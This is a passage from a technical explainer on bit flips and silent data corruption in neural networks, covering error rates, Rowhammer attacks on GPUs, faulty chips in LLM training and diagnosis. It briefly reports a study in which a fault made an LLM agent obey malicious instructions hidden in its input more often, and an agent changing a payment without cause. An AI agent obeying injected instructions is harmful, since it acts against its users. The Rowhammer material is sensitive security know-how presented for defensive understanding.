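Wen and colleagues call faulty logic, language switching, early stopping and garbled text hallucinations, though the term would normally cover only faulty logic. At the lowest bit error rates, faulty logic was the most common kind. In mathematics, language switching and early stopping appeared as the rate rose, and garbled text dominated at high rates. In programming, faulty logic dominated up to a rate of 10⁻⁹, and above that rate all the corrupted answers were garbled.

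The finding about low rates is weaker than it looks, because small models often get such problems wrong on sound hardware, and those mistakes are mostly faulty logic too. Wen and colleagues do not report how the wrong answers were distributed without faults. Sun and colleagues also found that most corrupted answers to mathematics problems were subtly wrong and not visibly distorted, but they counted any answer that disagreed with the correct one, which seems to include mistakes the models would have made anyway.

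Comparing runs with and without one known fault gives clearer evidence. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In each run, they flipped two bits of one weight in a model with 27 to 30 billion weights. On a test of smart-home commands, the share of fully correct responses fell from 75.6% to 71.4%.

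Some of the damage was obvious, such as when a model repeated a single token until it reached its length limit. On a multi-step test, one model did this in 11.3% of the faulty runs. If each weight has 16 bits, two random flips include the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time, so that bit may explain most of these cases. But a newer model did the same in only 1.3% of runs, so the position of the flip can't be the whole explanation.

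Agents sometimes recovered from less severe errors. When the first of these models sent a tool a request in the wrong format, it still completed the task in 24.4% of cases, for instance by detecting that nothing had changed and trying again. Other faults led to the wrong action even though the text was fluent and the request valid. In one example an agent misread a number, and in another an agent changed a payment without good reason. Rubey and colleagues do not say how common such cases were.

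They also repeated the whole test on a model with one random fault that had earlier made it obey malicious instructions hidden in its input. The success rate of such attacks rose from 31% to 43%, but a check of ordinary performance would not have detected the fault, because the model completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks than before. This fault was not typical, since random faults on average hardly changed the success rate.

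### How many flips an error rate means

A bit error rate of one in a billion sounds tiny, but a language model has a very large number of bits. With 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, the expected number of flips is

8,000,000,000 × 16 × 10⁻⁹ = 128

About eight of the flips would hit a top exponent bit. At the same rate, ResNet-50, the image classifier with 25 million weights, would have 0.4 flips on average. A language model can therefore fail at a much lower bit error rate than ResNet-50, even if it is no more sensitive to each flip.

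Wen and colleagues justify their range of rates with a list of typical values for different hardware. The last column below applies those values to the model with 8 billion weights.

| Hardware | Bit error rate | Expected flips |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre main memory with error correction | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ | 0.13 to 1.3 |
| Memory on the chip, normal voltage | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ | 13 to 1,280 |
| Memory on the chip, lowered voltage | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,280 to 12,800 |
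| Systems exposed to radiation | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 128,000 to 1.3 million |

At the lowest rate, about 88% of runs would contain no flip. Wen and colleagues ran each setting ten times, so the ten runs together would have contained about one flip. Most of the faulty logic they recorded at that rate must therefore have come from the models themselves. Flips in top exponent bits may explain the change to garbled text in programming. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, a model with 1 billion weights would have about 16 flips, one of which would on average hit a top exponent bit. Above that rate, nearly every run would include such a flip.

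The list also mixes different kinds of memory. Wen and colleagues wanted to simulate errors in the small, fast memory on the chip, but applied the rates to every weight. In a data centre, most of a large model's weights are in main memory, and only a small part is on the chip at any moment. The list also doesn't give the period over which the errors occur, which matters because uncorrected errors accumulate. The higher rates are more plausible outside data centres, because cheap or outdated hardware often has no error correction, as Chen, Tan and colleagues note in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*.

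Wen and colleagues found the attention and feed-forward layers more fragile than the table that converts tokens into numbers. Differences in size complicate this comparison, because the feed-forward layers alone typically hold more than 60% of the weights and so receive most of the flips when the flip rate is the same throughout the model.

Flipping random bits may not match the pattern of some faults, even when the number of flips is realistic. Tung and colleagues simulated GPU defects and found that about half of the wrong values were zeros. A single zero is much less dangerous than a value of 10³⁷, but defects in the chip's control circuits often wiped out or corrupted a large share of the results at once.

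### What happens in deployed services

Records from working GPUs suggest that memory errors rarely reach a model. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation of a research computer with 1,168 GPUs. Error correction repaired single flips automatically, and the system did not log them. Double flips were rare and set off recovery procedures. Errors in the rest of the GPU hardware were more than 30 times as frequent as errors in GPU memory. But such logs contain only errors that the hardware detected.

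Meta (2025) reports that soft errors had historically been reduced to about one fault per million devices, while silent data corruption, which goes undetected, now occurs at about one per thousand, often because of defects in the chips. It does not give the period these figures cover. It warns that a persistent fault can affect language model outputs and reach thousands of users, but gives no count of wrong answers.

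Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's language model services between April and June 2025. About 60% were failures of the software that runs the models, most often timeouts. None of their categories covers silent hardware corruption. Monitoring for failed requests and slow responses would not detect a fluent wrong answer, so such corruption may still have occurred.

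Software can also corrupt a model's answers without a crash or warning, so a strange answer from a deployed model is weak evidence of a flipped bit. The optimisations that make a service fast sometimes introduce such errors. The tool *Ekka* diagnoses them by comparing the faulty service with a trusted version of the same model.

A rough calculation suggests that soft errors spoil very few answers. At Cavagnero and colleagues' rate of one error per GPU every three to four years, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have about 80 a day. Assuming the fleet produced a billion answers a day and each error silently spoiled one, about one answer in 13 million would be affected. If each error stayed in a stored weight and spoiled 1,000 answers, the figure would be one in 13,000. Models make ordinary mistakes far more often than either rate. A defective chip could do more damage than a soft error, because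 it can give wrong results for weeks.

To replace these assumptions with a measurement, a company would have to record which chip produced each answer and recompute a random sample of the answers on hardware it had checked, using the same random choices of tokens. It would also have to allow for harmless rounding differences, which occasionally change a token when two tokens have almost equal scores.

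## Bit flips caused on purpose

Random bit flips cause few wrong answers, largely because most bits in a network have little effect on its output. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip can target those with a large effect. The fault is in the hardware, as with a soft error, but the attacker chose it, as with an adversarial example.

### How reading memory can change it

The main memory of a computer or graphics card stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, with the cells packed closely in rows. The charge slowly leaks, so the chip restores every row many times a second. Reading one row over and over disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows, and if a cell's charge changes enough before the chip restores it, the bit flips. Engineers call this effect Rowhammer.

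The attacker's program reads only its own memory, but the flip may occur in a row that belongs to another program. The attacker can flip only bits stored in certain weak cells in each chip. To damage a particular weight, the attacker has to get the victim's network stored so that the weight lies on a weak cell.

The flip leaves the cell undamaged, so it meets the definition of a soft error, which does not mention the cause.

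### Searching for the worst bits

Earlier tests with random errors had been reassuring. In one, a CIFAR-10 network lost no more than 5% of its accuracy when 2,600 of its 2.5 million weights were corrupted. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) looked for the worst case. They flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights and measured the accuracy after each flip. They tested every bit of eight small networks that read handwritten digits. Testing every bit of VGG16's 138 million weights would have taken about 942 days, so for the largest networks they sampled 20,000 weights and flipped only the top exponent bit.

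A weight counted as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits cut accuracy by more than a tenth. In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. The share is about half because flipping the top exponent bit of a negative weight usually produces a huge negative value, which ReLU replaces with zero. In the remaining network, whose activation function lets negative values through, 99% of the weights were vulnerable.

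For VGG16 the share was 42.1%. If only one of the 32 bits in each of those weights is dangerous, a random flip does serious damage with a probability of

42.1% / 32 ≈ 1.3%

An attacker who can choose which bit to flip needs one flip, while random flips would take about 76 on average. Hong and colleagues also simulated "blind" attackers, who could cause flips in the victim program's memory but not control where they landed. Using records of 12 real memory chips, they ran 25 trials per chip. On average, 15.6 of the 25 attacks succeeded, and they did so by causing many flips.

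Storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers seemed to be a good defence, because one flip can then change a weight by at most 128 steps. Hong and colleagues found no vulnerable weights in an 8-bit version of one small network. But Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, showed that a few well-chosen flips together could still ruin an 8-bit network. Their search relies on an estimate for each bit:

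change in loss ≈ (gradient of the loss for that weight) × (change in the weight if the bit flips)

The search tries flipping the most promising bit in each layer, keeps the flip that raises the loss most, and repeats. It is modelled on the fast gradient sign method for altering pictures, but limits the number of bits flipped. Flipping 13 of ResNet-18's 93 million bits cut its ImageNet accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

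### Attacks on real graphics cards

Both 2019 studies simulated the flips in the networks they attacked. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000. They found only eight, and used four of them against five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit weights and accuracies between 57% and 80%. For each flip, they moved the network in memory up to 50 times so that the flip hit different weights, and reported the worst result. Two flips hit the top exponent bit and cut accuracy to about 0.1% or less. The other two hit fraction bits and never changed accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

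The attack required the attacker and the victim to take turns on the same card, with error correction off and a memory manager that quickly hands freed memory to the next program. The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA urged customers to switch on error correction. Error correction slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, nobody was actively exploiting the weakness at the time.

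A later attack, *GPUBreach* (2026), targets the card's page tables, which record where each program's data lies in memory. An attacker who corrupts their own table in the right way can read and write the rest of the card's memory, and could then replace a network's weights instead of flipping their bits one by one.

Error correction stopped both of these attacks, but not the one that Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPUThor*. With error correction off, they produced between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, compared with 16 in the 2025 attack. Error correction on these cards appears to work on blocks of 16 bytes, and two flips in one block are more than it can repair. If n flips land at random among B blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is roughly

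n² / (2B)

The most vulnerable card had about 23,600 flips in each tested section of memory, and each section holds about 4.2 million blocks. The formula gives 66 double flips per section, or about 265 in the four sections tested, and Lin and colleagues counted 306. Flips landing in the same block by chance can therefore explain most of the double flips. The card also had two triple flips, which the code cannot reliably detect.

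With error correction on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until a reset. In one case the card treated three flipped bits as a single-bit error, changed a fourth bit and kept running as if the data were correct. The researchers used errors like this to take control of the host computer.

NVIDIA changed its advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), which supports shared research computing, NVIDIA now recommends combining error correction with isolation of the host computer's memory, monitoring memory errors and reviewing who shares each card. Error correction alone is no longer enough, and The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the researchers see no full remedy without new hardware. Lin and colleagues produced no flips on the cards they tested with high-bandwidth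 memory, the type in server GPUs such as the A100 and H100. Attacks designed for that memory might do better, but so far the demonstrated danger is mainly to shared workstation cards.

### When chance finds the worst bit

Random errors can occasionally do as much damage as an attack. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped random bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives less probability to the words that actually come next. The model's perplexity is normally about 25, and they counted anything above 100 as a collapse. The model collapsed in 26 of 500 trials (5.2%), with a worst perplexity of 6,442.

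Each trial used a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 200,000 flips. This is 30 times the highest rate that Wen and colleagues list for hardware exposed to radiation. But when Liu and Chen examined some of the collapses, they found single bits that could cause a collapse on their own. Flipping one of these bits raised perplexity to about 2,480.

The 5.2% also allows a rough estimate of how rare such bits are. If every collapse came from a single critical bit, and there were K of them, then

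1 − (1 − 0.0003)ᴷ = 0.052, so K ≈ 180

That is about one in four million of the bits tested, or fewer if some collapses needed several flips together. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁹, the chance of flipping any of the 180 would be about one in 5.6 million.

These bits are dangerous because their weights multiply unusually large activations. A change Δw in a weight changes the layer's output by x · Δw, where x is the incoming activation. In OPT-125M, the critical bits belonged to weights that multiply an activation reaching about 6, while its neighbours mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. The same flip therefore changes the layer's output roughly 30 times as much there. Critical bits in two larger models also belonged to weights that multiply the most extreme activation in their layer.

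| Network and number format | Random flips | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 32-bit floating point | 1 flip: about a 1.3% chance of losing over a tenth of its accuracy | 1 flip causes such a loss |
| ResNet-18, 8-bit | 100 flips: accuracy falls by less than 1 point | 13 flips: accuracy falls to 0.1% |
| OPT-125M, 8-bit | About 200,000 flips: collapse in 5.2% of trials | 1 flip: perplexity rises from 25 to 2,480 |
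| Llama-2-7B, 8-bit | 15.5 million flips: collapse in 0.1% of trials | 1 flip: perplexity rises from 5 to 21,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 15.7 million flips: collapse in 3.4% of trials | 1 flip: perplexity rises from 6 to 428,000 |

Testing a classifier with random noise on pictures is misleading in the same way, since the noise rarely produces the small change that fools it. Even a deliberate search can miss the worst case, so a network that survives one may still have a single bit whose flip would make it collapse. The gradient-based search needed between 2 and 18 flips to make the eight unprotected models collapse, although flipping one particular bit was enough in at least three of them.

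### How flipped weights differ from altered inputs

An attack through the input only requires putting something in front of a camera or sending the network a file. A Rowhammer attacker has to run a program on the same machine as the network, and that machine's memory must have suitable weak cells. The attacker also has to know the weights to choose the best bits to flip, although in a floating-point network, targeting any top exponent bit works quite often.

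A flipped weight can affect every user until someone reloads the network, whereas an altered picture affects only the answer to that picture, and a sticker affects only the cars that pass it.

This breadth also limits how far the attack can lower accuracy. Input attacks can push an ordinary classifier's accuracy to nearly 0%, because the attacker designs a separate change for each picture. Rakin and colleagues could lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to about 10%, the level of random guessing, because one damaged network had to misclassify all the pictures. However, Hong and colleagues found single flips that made a network misclassify one chosen picture while lowering its overall accuracy by less than 5%. An operator would be much less likely to notice such a flip than damage that reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

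### Mechanism or intent

Failures are better classified by mechanism than by intent, because a blind attacker's flips may look exactly like random ones. A deliberately flipped weight is therefore a soft error. Liu and Chen similarly treat cosmic rays and attackers as sources of the same kind of fault, and distinguish attackers by their knowledge.

Whether a bit flip was deliberate or accidental, an operator can find it by comparing the stored weights with a clean copy, and repair it by reloading that copy. Adversarial training on altered pictures isn't designed to protect the weights. Rakin and colleagues tried the equivalent for weights by training a network with one harmful bit flip per batch, but it didn't help. They think the search space is so large that some of the 93 million bits will always remain vulnerable.

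The usual estimates of risk do not apply to deliberate bit flips, because a failure rate in FIT is valid only if faults arrive at some natural rate, and an attacker can cause them at will. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, the A6000 marked itself as defective within 18 hours. An operator who treated this as ordinary wear would replace the card, and the attacker could start again on the new one. To stop the attack, the operator would have to keep untrusted programs off the card.

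Which protections work also depends on whether the bit flips are deliberate. RADAR, one of the defences that Liu and Chen tested, stores a short checksum for each group of weights and suppresses any group whose checksum no longer matches. An attacker who knows the scheme can flip a second bit so that the checksum matches again. In every trial with dense random errors, RADAR suppressed so much of the network that all four tested models collapsed.

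Liu and Chen propose mixing the activations before each multiplication and adjusting the weights to match, so that no single weight meets an extreme activation. None of the four models they tested this way collapsed in 1,000 random trials, and six of eight survived 100 chosen flips. The method added 5% to 14% to the time to process a prompt and up to 10% to the time to generate each token. It protects against both random and deliberate flips because it reduces the harm from each one. Error correction relies on flips being rare within each block, which is reasonable to assume of cosmic rays but not of an attacker who can keep causing flips.

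## Faulty chips during training

An operator can undo a flipped bit in a finished network by reloading a clean copy of the weights. If a chip makes mistakes during training, there may be no clean copy, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Training a large language model uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, so some are likely to make mistakes.

### How one wrong value reaches the weights

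Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text and the program computes the loss. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which measures how each weight affects the loss. In a large run, groups of chips each process part of the batch and then average their gradients. One wrong gradient therefore affects every copy of the model. The copies remain identical, so comparing their weights does not reveal the error.

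The optimiser is the part of the program that changes the weights. A common one, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Leaving out some small corrections, it then changes the weight by

−η · m / √v

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, use β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

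Suppose the gradient for one weight is 1 at every step except one, when a fault makes it −1,000. Before the fault, the weight moves by one learning rate per step. At the faulty step, the average m falls to about −99, v rises to about 1,000, and the weight moves about three learning rates in the wrong direction. Because m recovers by only a tenth per step, the weight keeps moving the wrong way for 44 steps and ends up about 30 learning rates from where it was. m then becomes positive again, but v is still so large that each correct step is about a thirtieth of its normal size. The weight gets back to its starting point about 800 steps after the fault. In a real run, the gradient would change as the weight moved, so recovery could be faster or slower.

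Most large runs limit the damage by clipping, which scales all the gradients down together if their combined size (their norm) exceeds a set limit. But with a limit of 1 and 60 million weights, an ordinary gradient is only about 0.00013, so a single corrupted one can still be thousands of times too large after clipping. If a gradient is infinite, the program divides the limit by infinity, gets zero, and discards the whole batch, including the work of every healthy chip. When Altenbernd and colleagues switched clipping off, v became infinite for some weights, which then stopped changing, and training stalled.

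If a faulty chip changes the weights in a way that raises the loss, later gradient updates gradually correct the error. A change that doesn't affect the loss isn't corrected this way, so it can last until the end of training.

### Soft errors and defective chips

A soft error leaves the hardware undamaged, so the same chip should do the same calculation correctly next time. Silent data corruption is a broader term for any wrong result that hardware produces without raising an alarm. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the corruption seen in large training runs to latent defects, which are flaws that cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough wear. These errors recur, so they are not soft errors in the strict sense.

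The best evidence comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks calculations during training. In 35 million GPU-hours, it detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and all of them recurred on the same GPUs after anything from seconds to days. One GPU passed every test after a reboot, but its fault returned a month later. Another sometimes got a single matrix multiplication wrong, returning a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity instead of −8.58 × 10²⁰.

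AEGIS compares two runs of the same calculation, so it could also have detected a one-off soft error. Cavagnero and colleagues estimated one soft error per GPU every three to four years, which would mean 1,000 to 1,300 in 35 million GPU-hours. AEGIS found none. It checked only some of the calculations, and error correction would have repaired most flips in memory, but the gap suggests that few soft errors silently corrupt training on such GPUs. However, AEGIS found only 13 faulty GPUs, so soft errors could still account for up to about a fifth of the cases it can detect, at the 95% confidence level.

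Many defects develop after a chip enters use, so testing it beforehand is not enough. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Of the confirmed cases, 25% were detected before deployment, 25% within two months and 40% only after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Some GPUs failed only on particular operations or ranges of numbers, so standard stress tests missed more than 60% of them.

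### What companies have found in large runs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on about 16,000 GPUs, stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of these stops, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Ma and colleagues attribute six of the unexpected stops to silent data corruption.

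That count leaves out any unnoticed corruption. Only three of the 18 incidents that AEGIS detected caused a visible training failure. If the same ratio applied to Llama 3, there would be about 30 more cases beyond the six known ones. This is little more than a guess, since the two companies used different hardware and Meta may have found some of its six cases through testing.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a system that immediately repeats any training step with suspicious measurements. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, or about one step in 6,700. This figure excludes any corruption that did not look suspicious. The system also compared checksums from each chip to find faulty chips within minutes, which could take many hours in earlier runs.

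Without such a system, engineers tend to suspect the software. In one case at ByteDance, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved weights. The loss jumped in six of them, at different steps, whereas a software bug would usually cause trouble at the same step each time. In another case, a corrupted number crashed the program later on, and the error message pointed to correct code. By mid-2026, ByteDance had found 40 defective GPUs by replaying the exact training work that had gone wrong and comparing the results with those from healthy GPUs.

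### Training on machines known to be faulty

Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair ran the same training program, set up so that healthy machines always gave identical results. Any difference therefore came from the faulty hardware.

They first compared individual computations, replacing each wrong result with the right one before the next computation began. Three machines made no errors in this test. The worst got 2.9% of the values in its forward attention computations wrong, while another got fewer than one in ten billion wrong. Some of the wrong values were more than 100 times too large or too small. The test may understate the problem, because the constant checking slowed the chips down and made errors rarer.

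The second test let errors build up within a training step, then restored the correct weights. The length of the gradient error never exceeded 5.1% of the length of the true gradient. Individual values can therefore be badly wrong while the step as a whole still goes in nearly the right direction.

In the third test, the errors went uncorrected. The weights on the faulty machines drifted further and further from those on the healthy ones, yet the loss curves were almost identical. One machine made no errors until step 450, and then its weights quickly began to drift too. The weights on most machines drifted at similar rates, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only start the drift, and that the shape of the loss determines how fast it grows.

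Drift did not usually make a model worse. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing language model, meaning they trained it further, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, CosmosQA, the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%, and nearly all the others scored within one percentage point of that. Models from faulty machines gave different answers from the healthy machine's model on up to about 6% of questions, but a model trained on a healthy machine with the examples in a different order also gave different answers on 6.7%.

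The exception was a machine on which the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and its model scored 0% on CosmosQA. That is worse than random guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. On other machines the loss jumped earlier, and the remaining training repaired the damage.

### When training is easily upset

The same faults do more harm if training is already unstable. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) trained models from scratch with different optimiser settings on 12 faulty machines.

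| Learning rate | β₂ | Worst final loss, compared with a healthy machine | Machines with a loss more than 0.5% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.17% higher | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | 0.27% higher | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 3.08% higher | 6 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | Training failed on one machine | 5 |

They attribute the results to unstable training at these settings, which also caused jumps in the loss on healthy machines. The longer running average may also contribute. In the example with a gradient of −1,000, setting β₂ to 0.95 would cut the movement in the wrong direction from about 30 times the learning rate to about 5 times. The average v would be close to normal after about 250 steps instead of 9,000.

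The high learning rate in the last row gave the best result on healthy hardware, so developers cannot simply choose the safest settings. But they could take extra care early in training. When Pei and colleagues used the same high rate but started from weights trained for 2,000 steps on a healthy machine, the worst loss was only 0.05% higher.

### Which faults do lasting harm

Real defects are hard to control, so other researchers inject faults. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training small language models on one GPU. As in image classifiers, only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Faults in the forward pass usually did little harm, but faults in the backward pass corrupted the gradients directly and could raise the loss for many steps.

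They then trained models of three sizes for 10,000 steps, with faults that lasted one to five steps and occurred about once every 100 steps. In a third set of runs, the program checked for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates and repeated any suspicious step.

| Weights in the model | Final loss without faults | With faults | With faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
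| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The unprotected models ended up about where a fault-free model had been 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by roughly 30 to 40 steps. Meta planned about 1.2 million steps for the initial training of its largest Llama 3 model. If its six known cases had each set training back by 40 steps, the total loss would have been 0.02% of the run. Training could lose far more time if a defective chip went unnoticed for days, or if engineers spent weeks looking for a software bug, as they sometimes do.

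The amount of damage an error does at first is a poor guide to how long the damage lasts. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of two small language models at 1% of training steps. In an attention step, a language model computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares one token's query with other tokens' keys to set how much each of those tokens counts, then adds up their values in those proportions.

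Corrupted values caused large jumps in the loss, which faded as training continued. Corrupted queries and keys hardly changed the loss at first but left it higher at the end. The model compares queries with keys and turns the results into proportions that add up to one, so even a huge error in a query or key cannot make the result huge. The error can still make the model use information from the wrong tokens, and the next weight updates are then based on that mistake.

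In the backward pass, the location of the fault mattered much less than the size of the gradients. A gradient of about one millionth has the exponent 107, or 01101011 in binary. Flipping the fourth bit from the left turns a 0 into a 1 and multiplies the gradient by 65,536. If the program first multiplies all gradients by 2¹⁵, the exponent becomes 122, or 01111010. Flipping the same bit now divides the gradient by 65,536, which does little harm. The program divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before it updates the weights.

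### How well the protections work

Xia and colleagues combine this scaling with two checks on the forward pass. They compute every query and key twice and look for sudden changes in the size of the activations. They tested the combination on two models with about 1 billion and 0.6 billion weights, injecting 813 faults over 814 steps. When each fault corrupted ten numbers, the final loss rose by about 0.02 without protection and by less than 0.0001 with it. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, unprotected training broke down, while protected training ended with a loss about 0.0006 above normal. The protection slowed training by 1.65% for the larger model and 6.76% for the smaller one.

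In both injection studies, the researchers switched the fault off before repeating a step. That is realistic for a soft error, but a defective chip can produce the same error again. Zheng and colleagues found some GPUs that failed in every replay, so repeating the step on the same chip would never work. Others failed in about one replay in 100 million, so repeating the step would usually work. In both cases the defective chip would remain in use, so Google's practice of removing it is safer.

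Checksums can catch some of the errors that these methods miss. Ma and colleagues could not detect corruption reliably with checksums. Lei and colleagues found that ordinary rounding errors in 16-bit numbers hide many faults, and had more success with checksums calculated from 32-bit results. Their full system, AEGIS, slowed training by 0.86% but missed at least one faulty GPU, whose errors were in a part of the model that it did not check.

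### Why the damage looks like insufficient training

If a chip corrupts an answer, running the model again on a working chip gives the right one. This does not work for a fault during training, because the fault affects the model's weights, and a working chip will then compute the same wrong answer every time. Comparing the weights with the stored copy will not reveal the fault either, because the stored copy came from the same faulty run.

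To repair the model, developers have to go back to weights saved before the fault and train again from there. They may not know how far back to go, because Zheng and colleagues found that wrong values appeared well before any visible change in the loss. Several sets of saved weights may therefore already contain damage. Further training may also repair some of the damage, as it did after the loss jumped in the middle of fine-tuning, even on faulty machines.

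In the terms used for the three causes, g(x) = f(x) but f(x) ≠ y(x), and further optimisation might have prevented the error. The finished model therefore meets the definition of insufficient training, although the original fault was in the hardware. A model that has lost 3,000 steps of progress to faults can have the same loss as one stopped 3,000 steps too early. If the model affected by faults does badly on legal questions, its developers may suspect a coverage gap and add more legal texts. The extra training might help, although the original data were adequate and the defective chip could still be in use.

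## Finding the cause of a wrong answer, and what one repair does to the others

The same wrong answer can come from a flipped bit, an altered input or a gap in the training data, and each needs a different repair. An engineer can usually narrow down the cause by changing the machine, then the input, then the training data, one at a time. The machine comes first because restarting it can destroy the evidence of a hardware fault.

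### Testing the hardware

The engineer needs the exact numbers the network received, the versions of the software and weights, and the identity of the chip. Before anyone restarts the machine, the engineer should copy the weights out of its memory and compare their checksum with that of the stored original. A restart normally reloads the weights, which erases the evidence of any corruption in them.

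The next step is to run the same input twice, once on the original machine without reloading the weights and once on a different machine with a clean copy of them. If both runs give the right answer, the original fault was probably brief, such as a flipped activation. If only the original machine is wrong, it has a corrupted weight, unless the checksums match, in which case its chip is probably defective. If both are wrong, the cause is probably in the input or the training.

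A checksum mismatch shows that a weight has changed, but most flipped bits do no harm. To find out whether the change caused the wrong answer, the engineer can run the input with the corrupted weights on a healthy machine. Software can also cause a mismatch. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes checks during the training of a language model that caught defective GPUs and a software mistake. The program that saved the model's state had silently converted some numbers, so one process had 64-bit values where all the others had 32-bit ones.

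Matching weight checksums do not rule out a hardware fault. A bit flip in an activation leaves the weights unchanged, and if a chip corrupted the weights during training, the stored copy contains the same errors. A correct rerun is also weak evidence that the original chip is sound, since Zheng and colleagues found GPUs that failed in only about one replay in 100 million.

Repeating a calculation can also help check whether a hardware error caused a suspicious measurement during training. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that healthy hardware should give the same measurement again when the data and weights are the same. If a suspicious jump recurs, it probably came from the data or the training settings. This may be true of most suspicious measurements. When Google repeated training steps that had produced them, 94% of the repeats showed no hardware corruption.

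Sometimes it is not worth finding the exact machine that is faulty. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes replay tests that try to reproduce a fault on different machines, but also a quicker method. In a job with 9,600 GPUs, the company removes a whole group of eight machines, although usually only one or two are faulty.

### Why language models give different answers when rerun

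A language model can give different answers to the same prompt with nothing wrong. Rounding can change the answer even if the engineer turns off random token selection or reuses the same random numbers. A chip that processes several prompts in a batch may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounded result slightly, and that small difference can decide between two tokens with almost equal scores.

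Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this effect in a model with half a billion weights that always picked the highest-scoring token. They compared 32,640 token choices with each text processed alone and in a batch of 32. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, 320 choices changed. None changed in 32-bit precision, and none changed when they repeated the run with each text alone. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that answers also varied with the type and number of GPUs, and that 32-bit precision nearly removed the variation.

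An engineer who reruns a prompt alone or on a different GPU may therefore mistake a rounding difference for a flipped bit. An engineer may also wrongly conclude that rounding is harmless after testing texts of only one length. In another test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batching made no difference for texts of 512 tokens, but for texts of 384 tokens, it slightly changed the scores at more than half of the steps in batches of 8 or 16.

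The gap between the top two token scores helps distinguish rounding errors from faults. In one test with the other common 16-bit format, the gap was below 0.05 wherever the chosen token changed. If two runs diverge where the top token led by several points, a hardware or software fault is more likely than rounding.

Software faults can look much like hardware faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, an error much like the language switching that Wen and colleagues produced by flipping bits.

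The remaining bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. An operation that finds the most probable tokens sometimes picked entirely the wrong ones, depending on the batch size and the model's settings. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the operation ran correctly on ordinary processors. An engineer who only compared the chip with an ordinary processor might have blamed a defective chip. Running the same batch on several chips of the same type would help identify the cause, because a compiler bug should affect all of them rather than just one.

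### Testing the input

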